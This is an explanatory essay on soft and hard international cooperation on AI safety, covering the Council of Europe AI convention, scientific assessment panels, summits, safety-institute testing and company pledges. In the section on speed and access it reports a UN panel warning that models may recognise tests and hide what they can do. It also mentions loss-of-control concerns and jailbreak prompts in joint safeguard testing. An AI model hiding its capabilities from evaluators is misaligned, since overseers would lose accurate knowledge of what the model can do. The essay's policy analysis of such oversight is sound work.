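# Soft and Hard International Cooperation on AI Safety

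## What makes cooperation soft or hard

International cooperation on AI safety means governments working together to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm. It can range from non-binding statements to binding commitments verified by inspectors. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, issued a joint declaration on the risks of AI that imposed no legal obligations. An example of harder cooperation, from nuclear arms control, is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases to check.

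Most of what states have done about AI so far resembles Bletchley, but some well-known proposals are closer to the missile treaty. In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed governing work on superintelligence through an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for a single such institution had faded within a year because the problems were too varied and the politics too difficult for one global body.

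Governments seek international cooperation on AI safety because the technology spreads across borders. Their main concern is frontier models, the AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Developers train these models by running a vast number of arithmetic operations over data. The number of operations is called the training compute and is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training produces the model weights, a set of learned numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Only a handful of countries build the most advanced systems and chips, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, but borders do little to limit access to many of the models. A country that regulates its own developers strictly is therefore still exposed to models trained or misused elsewhere. Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes to test advanced models and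 study their risks, but these institutes have no authority over foreign laboratories.

Acting alone is also unattractive. Major powers and leading companies are competing for AI's economic and geopolitical rewards, and a state that restrains its own companies has no assurance that its rivals will do the same. The obvious answer is an agreement, but people disagree about what kind. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment expected non-binding agreements to come first because they thought treaties on many AI issues were out of reach in the short and medium term.

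### Three scales

People use "soft" and "hard" loosely, to mean several things at once. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) made the terms more exact by treating the hardness of an international arrangement as its position on three separate scales.

Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the states that accept it. A state injured by a breach of a binding agreement may make a legal claim, ask for reparation and, within limits, retaliate, whereas under a non-binding text it may only complain and apply political pressure. There are many ways to soften a duty without abolishing it. Some treaties ask states only to "endeavour" to do something. Others contain an escape clause. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, allows a party to withdraw if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Negotiators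 copied this clause word for word into most later arms control agreements.

Precision is how clearly a rule specifies what a state must do. A duty to license every training run above a stated number of FLOP would be precise, unlike a duty to ensure "adequate" oversight of powerful models. A precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less. They would slow down for a "drive slowly" sign, but not for a speed limit of 55.

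Delegation is the authority that states give third parties to interpret and apply rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Dispute settlement ranges from political bargaining, through mediation and arbitration, to courts whose decisions are binding. Rule-making ranges from a forum for negotiation to an agency that issues binding regulations. None of this requires a coercive sovereign to enforce the rules. "The Concept of Legalization" rejects such enforcement as a test of law because virtually no international institution would pass it.

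The scales vary independently, but they interact. In particular, a vague rule gives discretion to whoever has authority to interpret it. The original competition rules of the European Economic Community were mostly imprecise, but the European courts had authority to interpret them, and rulings and regulations made them more precise over time. Where no court or agency has that authority, the state that the rule is supposed to restrain decides what it means. At the 1998 Rome conference on an international criminal court, the United States pressed for clear and precise definitions of each offence because it wanted to avoid delegating broad authority to the court. For AI, likewise, much would depend on whether the government of the country that built the model or somebody else decides if a safety test was "adequate".

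Two of the five, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, use a shorthand for levels of obligation, precision and delegation. A capital letter marks a high level, a small letter a moderate level, and a dash a low level. A dash does not mean that the property is absent. In this notation, some of the cases that Abbott and colleagues classify are as follows.

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Notation |
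|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High | {O,P,D} |
| Original European Economic Community competition rules | High | Low | High | {O,–,D} |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low | {O,P,–} |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low | {O,–,–} |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975), an East–West accord on security and human rights | Low | High | Low | {–,P,–} |
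| World Bank | Low | Low | Moderate | {–,–,d} |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low | {–,–,–} |

The coding is rough. Elsewhere in the same article, the five call the Helsinki accord only moderately precise, which would be coded as a small p. They also warn against reading their list as a strict ranking. Even so, the Bletchley Declaration fairly clearly belongs in the bottom row.

### What each kind offers

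In a companion article, *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal asked when states would want hard law and when they would want soft law. According to Dominic Ricottone's wiki entry on the article, their case for hard law begins with credibility. A state that breaks a binding rule damages at least its reputation, and a treaty can also become part of domestic law, which makes it harder for a later government to drop. Hard law also makes later bargaining easier, because the parties have already settled their basic rules and expectations. Finally, the parties cannot foresee every case when they write a treaty, but they can appoint someone to decide the cases they did not foresee.

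Credibility matters for AI cooperation. Suppose two rival states are each considering whether to slow the training of new frontier models. Each would accept the delay if the other did, but neither wants to delay alone. A promise that one state can break without penalty gives the other little assurance.

Abbott and Snidal treat soft law as having advantages of its own, not as failed hard law. States can reach it more easily because they do not have to agree on every term or ratify the result. It also suits uncertainty, since states can act on what they know now and change course when they learn more. States that fixed a FLOP threshold by treaty in 2023 would have had to guess how much capability that amount of compute would produce three years later. Soft arrangements also limit a state's sovereignty less and leave room for compromise among states that want different things.

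Guzman, in a law article on how states design their agreements, lists formal treaty status, mandatory dispute settlement and monitoring as three separate tools that each give states more to lose from a violation and make compliance more likely. Yet states routinely leave them out. This must be partly because a government that uses these tools to hold others to an agreement will face the same consequences if it later wants to break the agreement itself. Abbott and colleagues decline to call more legalisation better, and their three scales do not measure whether states comply.

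### Legal force and intrusiveness

People who write about AI cooperation often classify horizon-scanning (systematically tracking emerging capabilities and risks) and convening (bringing governments, companies and experts together) as soft. They classify shared shutdown mechanisms, information-sharing and verification as hard.

The two lists mix two properties. One is legal force, which the obligation scale measures. The other is intrusiveness, or how far a measure reaches into a state's secrets, firms or decisions, which none of the three scales measures. The sorting makes some sense because deep access and binding law tend to go together. A state that opens its data centres to foreigners will usually want a written promise of the same in return. But Abbott and colleagues explicitly regard a rule's content and its legal form as distinct, and say that a declaration with no legal force could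 have exactly the same content as a treaty.

Cooperation can be intrusive without involving much delegation. American and Soviet inspectors examined each other's missile bases, which is about as intrusive as peacetime cooperation gets. Yet US–Soviet arms control treaties score low on delegation because the two governments verified compliance themselves and gave no third party authority over either of them.

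Separating the two properties gives four combinations.

| | Reaches little into secrets, firms or decisions | Reaches far into them |
|---|---|---|
| **Not legally binding** | The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 | A developer voluntarily lets a foreign safety institute test a frontier model before release |
| **Legally binding** | The Council of Europe's AI convention, for states that ratify it, once it enters into force | A treaty that caps training compute and sends inspectors into data centres (no such treaty exists) |

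Every activity on the usual two lists can fall in more than one cell of this table. A treaty can legally oblige states to convene once a year. A government can also let foreign experts verify what happens in a data centre as a gesture of good faith, without any legal duty to do so. Information-sharing ranges from publishing a policy report to disclosing the details of a weakness in an unreleased model, and either could be voluntary or compulsory.

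If a government objects to what inspectors would see, turning a treaty into a voluntary code will not help, because the inspectors would see the same things. If it objects to legal commitment, or expects to lose a ratification vote, it may accept a voluntary arrangement where it could not accept a treaty. A new binding instrument is also weak evidence of deep cooperation, because its text may require little of the parties.

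### Coding the Council of Europe's AI convention

The best text on which to test this distinction is a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Canada, took part in the negotiations, as did the European Union.

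In its obligations, the Council of Europe (2024) convention resembles any other treaty. States must ratify it to become parties, its duties mostly take the form "each Party shall", and the only reservation it permits is one for federal states. But the exemptions in Article 3 considerably narrow what it covers. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and national defence is excluded. The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exemption may matter most for AI safety, since it would usually cover a frontier model still in training.

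The convention is less strict about private companies, which build most frontier models, than about public bodies. A party must apply the convention to its own authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. It must also "address" the risks from other private actors, but it may do so either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), voluntary measures can count. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen to take other measures. Any party may also leave on three months' notice, without having to cite an extraordinary event as a party to the Test Ban Treaty must.

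A capital O, for high obligation, is the better reading of this convention. The duties that remain after the exemptions are legal duties, and Abbott and colleagues rated obligation as high in an earlier Council of Europe framework convention, on national minorities. A strict coder might still give it a small o, since contingent duties and escape clauses sit around the middle of the obligation scale.

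Precision is low. Parties must have "adequate" transparency requirements, promote reliability "as appropriate" and "seek to ensure" various results. The few exact provisions, such as the two-year deadline for a party's first report, concern procedure. The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes the principles as "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality". It adds that the recurring phrase "adopt or maintain" lets a party meet a duty with laws it already has, and that the drafters did not intend to create new human rights obligations. A government with reasonable data protection and anti-discrimination law could ratify without changing much.

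On delegation, the convention's main body is a Conference of the Parties, which is made up of the parties' representatives and has no fixed timetable. It receives reports, discusses problems and makes non-binding recommendations. Each party must also set up an independent national mechanism to oversee compliance, or designate an existing body. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about what the convention means must negotiate or find another peaceful way to settle the dispute. The convention provides for no court or inspectors. Abbott and Snidal use the dash for this sort of consultative body, so the convention as a whole is {O,–,–}, in the same row as the Vienna ozone convention.

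The convention is a useful example because it contains versions of the supposedly hard measures that require little of the parties. Parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information", which makes information-sharing binding but lets the sender choose what to share. Each party's own national body checks its compliance. Each party must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but nothing obliges it to stop anything. The text includes no threshold of training compute and no protection for model weights.

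Critics objected to the same features. SecurityWeek quoted Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the principles and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and doubted that anyone could enforce them effectively. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) somewhat overstates the national security clause by calling it a blanket exemption. Exempt activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the convention still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. The clause is still a problem because each party decides in the first instance what its security interests are.

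Stoyanova (2025) reads the convention more favourably in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. She found from the published drafts that the negotiators had lowered the level of protection, notably by deciding to regulate private actors only indirectly, but she argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weaker. The convention requires consistency with human rights law, and its principles could guide how that law develops. The European competition rules hardened in the same way, but here the interpreting court, most likely the European Court of Human Rights, would be applying a treaty other than the convention, and it has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada or Japan. The argument therefore has some force for European states but very little for the countries where most frontier models come from.

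Stoyanova also traces how the drafters arrived at this form. A 2020 feasibility study compared an ordinary convention, with more concrete obligations, with a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves states wide discretion in applying them. The study gave three reasons for a framework convention: detailed rules for AI might be premature, states would be more willing to bind themselves, and rigid regulation might obstruct innovation. The first two repeat Abbott and Snidal's arguments for soft law almost word for word, but here they support a treaty. The negotiators kept the legal form and softened the treaty through less precise obligations and weaker delegation.

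Even the capital O is so far only formal. The convention enters into force more than three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The signatories include the United States and the United Kingdom. China has not signed and took no part in the drafting. It could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it.

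The European Union's ratification, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May 2026, is the only one so far. The Union is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so all three required ratifications by member states are still missing. The Union has also declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, a regulation it had already passed in 2024.

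## Joint horizon-scanning and scientific assessment

Few governments can do horizon-scanning for AI well on their own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Even a government with a good safety institute may struggle to convince a rival that its findings are not just a negotiating position. Governments therefore pool the work in international scientific assessments, in which experts from many countries summarise what researchers know and where they disagree.

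Two such assessments of AI now exist. The British government, supported by the other governments at Bletchley Park, commissioned the International AI Safety Report in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and the latest full edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al.). The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Both draw on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988.

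| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Climate change | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, outside the military |
| **Experts** | Scientists in thematic working groups | More than 100 | 40, on three-year terms |
| **Final say over the text** | Governments, for the summary | The independent experts | The panel |
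| **Time per full report** | Five to seven years | About a year, with updates in between | A year, with thematic briefs in between |
| **Output so far** | Six full assessments | Interim report (2024), full editions (2025 and 2026), shorter updates | Preliminary report (July 2026) |

### From nomination to publication

The two AI bodies differ in how much say governments have over the authors. For the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies) each nominated one person, but only to an advisory panel. The panel gives technical feedback and does not endorse any policy, according to the report's *Second Key Update* (2025). Bengio and colleagues explain that the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content.

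Governments, through the General Assembly, appointed all 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, who write its reports. The members come from every UN regional group and include two each from the United States and China. Governments are not supposed to influence the work after that, so each member has promised not to take instructions from any government, and the staff who help draft the reports answer to the panel on matters of substance.

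Both bodies summarise existing research. Neither runs experiments or has a right to see confidential data. The IPCC relies on peer-reviewed literature, but much of the important work on AI appears outside peer review. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a study by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School, examined how the International AI Safety Report handled this in its first year. The Safety Report used published sources judged to be of high quality, including some that were not peer-reviewed, but had no way to take in classified or proprietary data. The UN panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so the panel does not cover the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

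The UN panel wrote its preliminary report in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its members broadly agree with the text but are not each expected to endorse every point. The British government set the original procedure for the International AI Safety Report and gave the chair full editorial control. Government representatives could comment on drafts and record a dissent. Ireland's representative recorded one in 2024, objecting that the interim report's tone was "excessively negative".

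The biggest difference from the IPCC is that neither AI body asks governments to approve any part of its reports. IPCC scientists write the full reports, but representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and gives governments a chance to soften the findings. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. However, a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later. The AI bodies' reports come out faster and are probably blunter, but any government can disregard them without contradicting itself.

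Governments don't have to act on a report once it is published. The UN panel must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that first took place in Geneva in July 2026, but the report is meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Such assessments belong in the bottom row of Abbott and Snidal's table, {–,–,–}. States also give up very little sovereignty by taking part. A government supplies a nominee or some money (Germany, Japan and Spain helped to pay for the UN panel) and discloses no secrets.

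### Two tracks, as proposed and as built

Pouget and colleagues published their study in August 2024, when the UN panel was still a proposal in a draft agreement. They drew on an expert workshop and concluded that no single body could do everything governments wanted. Broad membership makes a report more legitimate but slows it down, and peer review makes it more rigorous but excludes AI companies' latest data.

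Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce one through a process like the IPCC's, which would involve governments deeply, take several years and cover benefits as well as risks. Independent scientists would separately report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. The two processes would coordinate, perhaps through a formal memorandum, but neither would depend on the other. The scientists' report would need a permanent host, and none of the three candidates was ideal. The network of AI safety institutes had technical knowledge but few members. The OECD had long experience of producing annual reports but was unlikely to include China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from many countries, was less politically contentious but had weaker funding.

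Two tracks now exist, but the UN's AI panel is closer to its scientific committee on atomic radiation than to the IPCC. Governments review that committee's reports but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues had considered this model and thought it less suitable for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids the technology's economic benefits. They warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the material on risk and lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

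The first worry looks overstated so far. The UN panel's preliminary report covers topics as varied as crop forecasts and AI toys, but it also warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It adds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist. The second worry is harder to judge before the panel's first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

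The independent track has survived, but apparently without a permanent host. The 2026 International AI Safety Report still carries a publication number from the British government's technology department. Much of the visible coordination between the two tracks happens through people who work on both. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist, and at least three more members of the panel contributed to the 2026 report. The UN panel also cites that report for some of its central claims, including that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. This overlap saves work, but it makes agreement between the two tracks' reports weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups would be.

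### An early-warning network

An annual report is little use against dangers that emerge between editions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference's programme on AI safety, proposes one way to fill this gap. The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of the Chinese government's annual internet conference in Wuzhen. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who was also a co-author of the Carnegie and Oxford study, co-led the programme.

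In outline, countries would set up a shared monitoring network under the UN, through which developers and others would disclose their frontier models' capabilities and safety incidents. Participants would regularly test leading models together, using common benchmarks and platforms, and publish the results. A further mechanism, supported by the UN's scientific panel, would then identify emerging risks and classify them by severity. Experts would discuss routine risks among themselves, and specialised international organisations would join them for risks to a particular sector. The most serious risks would go to national representatives and, if necessary, to senior government leaders.

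The last step is the most useful part of the design because it would give findings a fixed route to the people who could act on them, which neither of the existing assessments has. But the proposal sets no threshold for when experts should refer a risk to heads of government, and that decision would be politically charged if the model belonged to a powerful country.

The proposal is also inconsistent about whether disclosure would be legally required. In one chapter, the World Internet Conference describes "proactive disclosure" by those who hold the information, but in another it would require companies and research institutions to carry out standardised risk assessments and share the results. A voluntary network would receive most of its information from the developers with the least to hide, while a compulsory one would need the kind of agreement that states have so far avoided. Nuclear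 safeguards and the World Health Organization's rules on reporting epidemics, the precedents cited for early detection, both rest on binding law.

The idea has had some diplomatic support. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the programme's next report, describes the chair's statement from an intergovernmental AI meeting in July 2026. The statement called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but it does not commit anyone to build them.

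### Speed and access

Frontier AI changes faster than any of these bodies can publish. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If that rate continued, task length would grow three- to eightfold between annual editions. Over six years, a typical IPCC cycle, it would grow more than a thousandfold even at the slower rate. An IPCC timetable is therefore far too slow for frontier models, and even an annual one is uncomfortably slow.

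Shorter updates help somewhat. The International AI Safety Report's second update, in November 2025, focused on technical safeguards and risk management. According to AAP's summary, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but how well the frameworks worked remained uncertain.

A summary of published research mostly describes models that developers have already built, however often it is published. The UN panel calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for good evidence may get it too late to use it. Forecasts and scenarios would better serve the purpose of horizon-scanning. Pouget and colleagues wanted the independent report to include them because they expected forecasts to become politicised if governments took part in the drafting.

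Publishing more often would also not improve access to evidence. Private companies have the best evidence, and they produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. According to the UN panel, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Developers also set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release widely, without external verification. Climate scientists face less of this problem because no company can withhold ocean temperatures from them.

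Even complete test results might mislead. The UN panel warns that models may recognise a test and hide what they can do. Researchers can look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but outside evaluators would need deeper access to closed models to do this.

Pouget and colleagues suggested trusted intermediaries as a remedy. An intermediary, possibly an AI safety institute, would collect data from companies, remove or aggregate the sensitive parts and pass on the rest. Even if participation remained voluntary, this would be much more intrusive than summarising published papers and might meet some of the same resistance as an inspection.

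### From diagnosis to rules

Governments could accept a timely, well-informed assessment and still not act on it. The usual argument for such assessments is that states need an agreed account of the risk before they can write precise rules about it. A treaty that capped training compute, for example, would need some agreement on how dangerous a model trained with a given amount of compute is likely to be. Pouget and colleagues similarly argue that shared scientific understanding does not guarantee cooperation but has been a necessary precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation.

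"Necessary" is too strong as a general claim. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Negotiators settled on that number in December 2023, before the International AI Safety Report had published anything. They could risk a guess because the Union has an executive, the European Commission, with authority to revise the threshold. The argument is more convincing for an agreement between the United States and China, which have no such common institution. Each would want good reasons for a number it might be unable to change.

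Climate change is the best-known test, and the result is mixed. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and two years later governments agreed a framework convention with general duties. The second assessment, in 1995, tentatively concluded that humans were influencing the climate. The Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997 and set legally binding numerical emissions targets for industrialised countries. Up to this point, the sequence fits the argument well, with scientific assessment followed by a vague treaty and then a precise one.

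After that, the obligations on emissions became softer even as scientific agreement became stronger. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target. By 2021 the IPCC called human influence on the climate unequivocal. The early assessments probably helped governments write rules, but growing scientific certainty did not make them willing to accept costly ones.

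There is some early evidence from AI as well. In 2025 the World Internet Conference found significant gaps in monitoring risks and sharing information about them, and the UN panel lists incident reporting as one way to track models after release. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report examined public information on 24 countries up to 31 August 2026. About two-thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half had them for laws, policies and ethical rules, but fewer than 30% had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

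These figures come from a single point in time, nine months after the earlier report, so they cannot show whether its diagnosis influenced anyone. They do suggest that governments have found it easier to write standards than to build systems for detecting when something has gone wrong.

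## Summits, institute networks and voluntary pledges

The most visible international cooperation on AI safety consists of meetings, mostly summits, which require little money or time. The Swiss government has budgeted nearly 6 million francs for the next summit in the main series, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and visiting governments contribute little more than a few days of their ministers' time.

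Hosts hope that regular meetings will lead participants to use terms such as "frontier model" in the same way, which would make the terms easier to define in a later treaty. They also hope that officials will get to know their counterparts and that companies will learn what governments expect of them. A minister or chief executive who attends a summit usually wants something to announce, and a skilful host can turn that into a public promise.

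The contacts are probably most valuable between countries that have few others. The United States and China have talked directly about AI, but *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) described their bilateral cooperation as tentative and narrow. Private meetings can help. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts confidential talks on international affairs, worked with Berkeley to bring Chinese participants and leading AI researchers together before the Bletchley summit, according to its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

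### How a declaration gets its wording

The host government normally writes a first draft of the summit statement and sends it to officials in the other capitals. They send back edits, the host looks for language that everyone can accept, and ministers or senior officials settle the last disputes at the summit. There is no vote, and a government that dislikes the result can decline to sign it but cannot block it.

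A summit's host wants many countries to sign its declaration, including the most powerful ones. The easiest way to keep a reluctant government from dropping out is to cut the sentence it objects to or make it vaguer. Vague wording also lets two governments sign the same sentence while meaning different things by it. Delegates at the India summit in February 2026 expected the declaration on a Friday, but it came out late on Saturday, endorsed by both the United States and China (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

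The first and latest summit declarations read very differently. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In New Delhi, a group three times as large agreed that "advancing secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). It also agreed to cooperate while "respecting national sovereignty" (The National, *New global AI declaration*, 2026).

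Consensus explains only part of this change. India chose the theme of its summit and cared more about access to AI and economic development than Britain had in 2023. But larger groups do find it harder to agree, and Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation on AI among like-minded allies because they have more common ground.

### Four summits and a UN forum

Each summit since 2023 has produced a declaration and at least one other thing that people can point to.

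| Meeting | Who signed | Who did not | A concrete product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No major AI power refused | The International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China attended the ministers' session but did not sign | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and international organisations | The United States and the United Kingdom | Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI that began with $400 million |
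| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, soon 91 | No major AI power refused | The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Nothing to sign | Not applicable | A regular hearing for the UN's scientific panel |

Bletchley's achievement was that the United States and China endorsed the same description of the danger, but their agreement went no further. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, backed government testing of new models before release. China also stayed out of the ministers' statement in Seoul six months later, so the wording on risk became more specific as the group shrank.

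In Paris the French hosts widened the agenda to jobs, culture, energy use and public-interest AI. The British government declined to sign the declaration, saying it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States also declined, and its vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. Because the two governments had nearly opposite reasons for refusing, no redrafting could easily have satisfied both.

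A year later, the same American administration signed the New Delhi Declaration. MeriTalk listed the European Union, Britain, China, Iran and Russia among the other signatories, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* noted that every G7 country had endorsed it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

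The United States signed the declaration even though Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI at the summit and urged other countries to build on American technology. He could do both because the declaration placed no obligations on the United States. The United States got a more definite result on the sidelines, where India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of semiconductors and counter Chinese AI efforts. This fits Kerry and colleagues' expectation about like-minded groups fairly well, although the cooperation concerned supply chains rather than safety.

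India also persuaded leading AI companies to pledge that they would publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems and improve their testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings. Both pledges are useful, but neither deals with dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, told Nolan that it was a good sign to have any commitments at all and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, was less satisfied. He said that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", yet these subjects were missing from the official outcome.

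The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance avoids the problem of signatures by having no declaration to sign. Governments and others speak, and the co-chairs summarise what they heard. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that the first session drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries. That is far more countries than any of the summits had. Many of them have no frontier developers and few other places to question the countries that do.

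The disagreements in Geneva were partly about who should take part. Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, spoke for the roughly forty governments of the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet. He called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, in which companies, researchers and civil society have a real role alongside states (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). He also named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. Participants can state such differences at a forum without a negotiated text, but they have no reason to resolve them there.

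Rösti announced there that the next summit in the main series would take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the particle physics laboratory CERN, will run the preparations. Switzerland wants to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical use, and to involve developing countries.

### The institute network

The safety institutes have produced more technical work than the summits. At Seoul, several governments agreed to link their institutes, and in November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation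 and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year.

The network gives its members practice in testing the same model in the same way, but it has no treaty and no authority over its members or any developer. Consistent testing is difficult because small differences in the wording of a prompt or the instructions to a grader can change a result. It matters because two governments that disagree about a model's safety need to know whether the disagreement comes from the model or from their testing methods.

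One joint exercise, led by Singapore, examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Testers from nine members used two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, including Mandarin, French, Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Another language model then rated each answer as acceptable or not, and human speakers of the language checked the ratings.

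The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated judge both varied with the language and the type of harm. The variation in the judge's reliability is arguably the more important finding because most large-scale safety testing depends on such judges. The testers concluded that they needed culturally adapted translations, more thorough checks of the judge's instructions, and clearer guidance for the human reviewers.

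These findings are about method and do not certify any model as safe. The choice of models also made the exercise politically easy, because the institutes needed no company's permission to test public weights and no government had to reveal anything about its own security. Testing an unreleased model is more intrusive. The British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in late 2024, but they needed Anthropic's permission.

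### What companies have promised

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, brokered by the British and South Korean governments. The companies came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and included China's Zhipu AI. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess its models for severe risks and at what threshold it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold.

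This was a demanding promise for a voluntary agreement. It was moderately precise, because it specified a document and a deadline, the Paris summit nine months later. But each company would choose its own thresholds and decide whether it had crossed them, so the commitments involved no delegation. They also imposed nothing on states, which acted only as hosts and witnesses.

The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are much less specific. King Charles III met AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation then developed the text in confidential talks and published it on 4 December, when the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace. In ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI said the King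 could gather these leaders partly because of royal glamour and partly because Britain is outside the contest between the United States and China.

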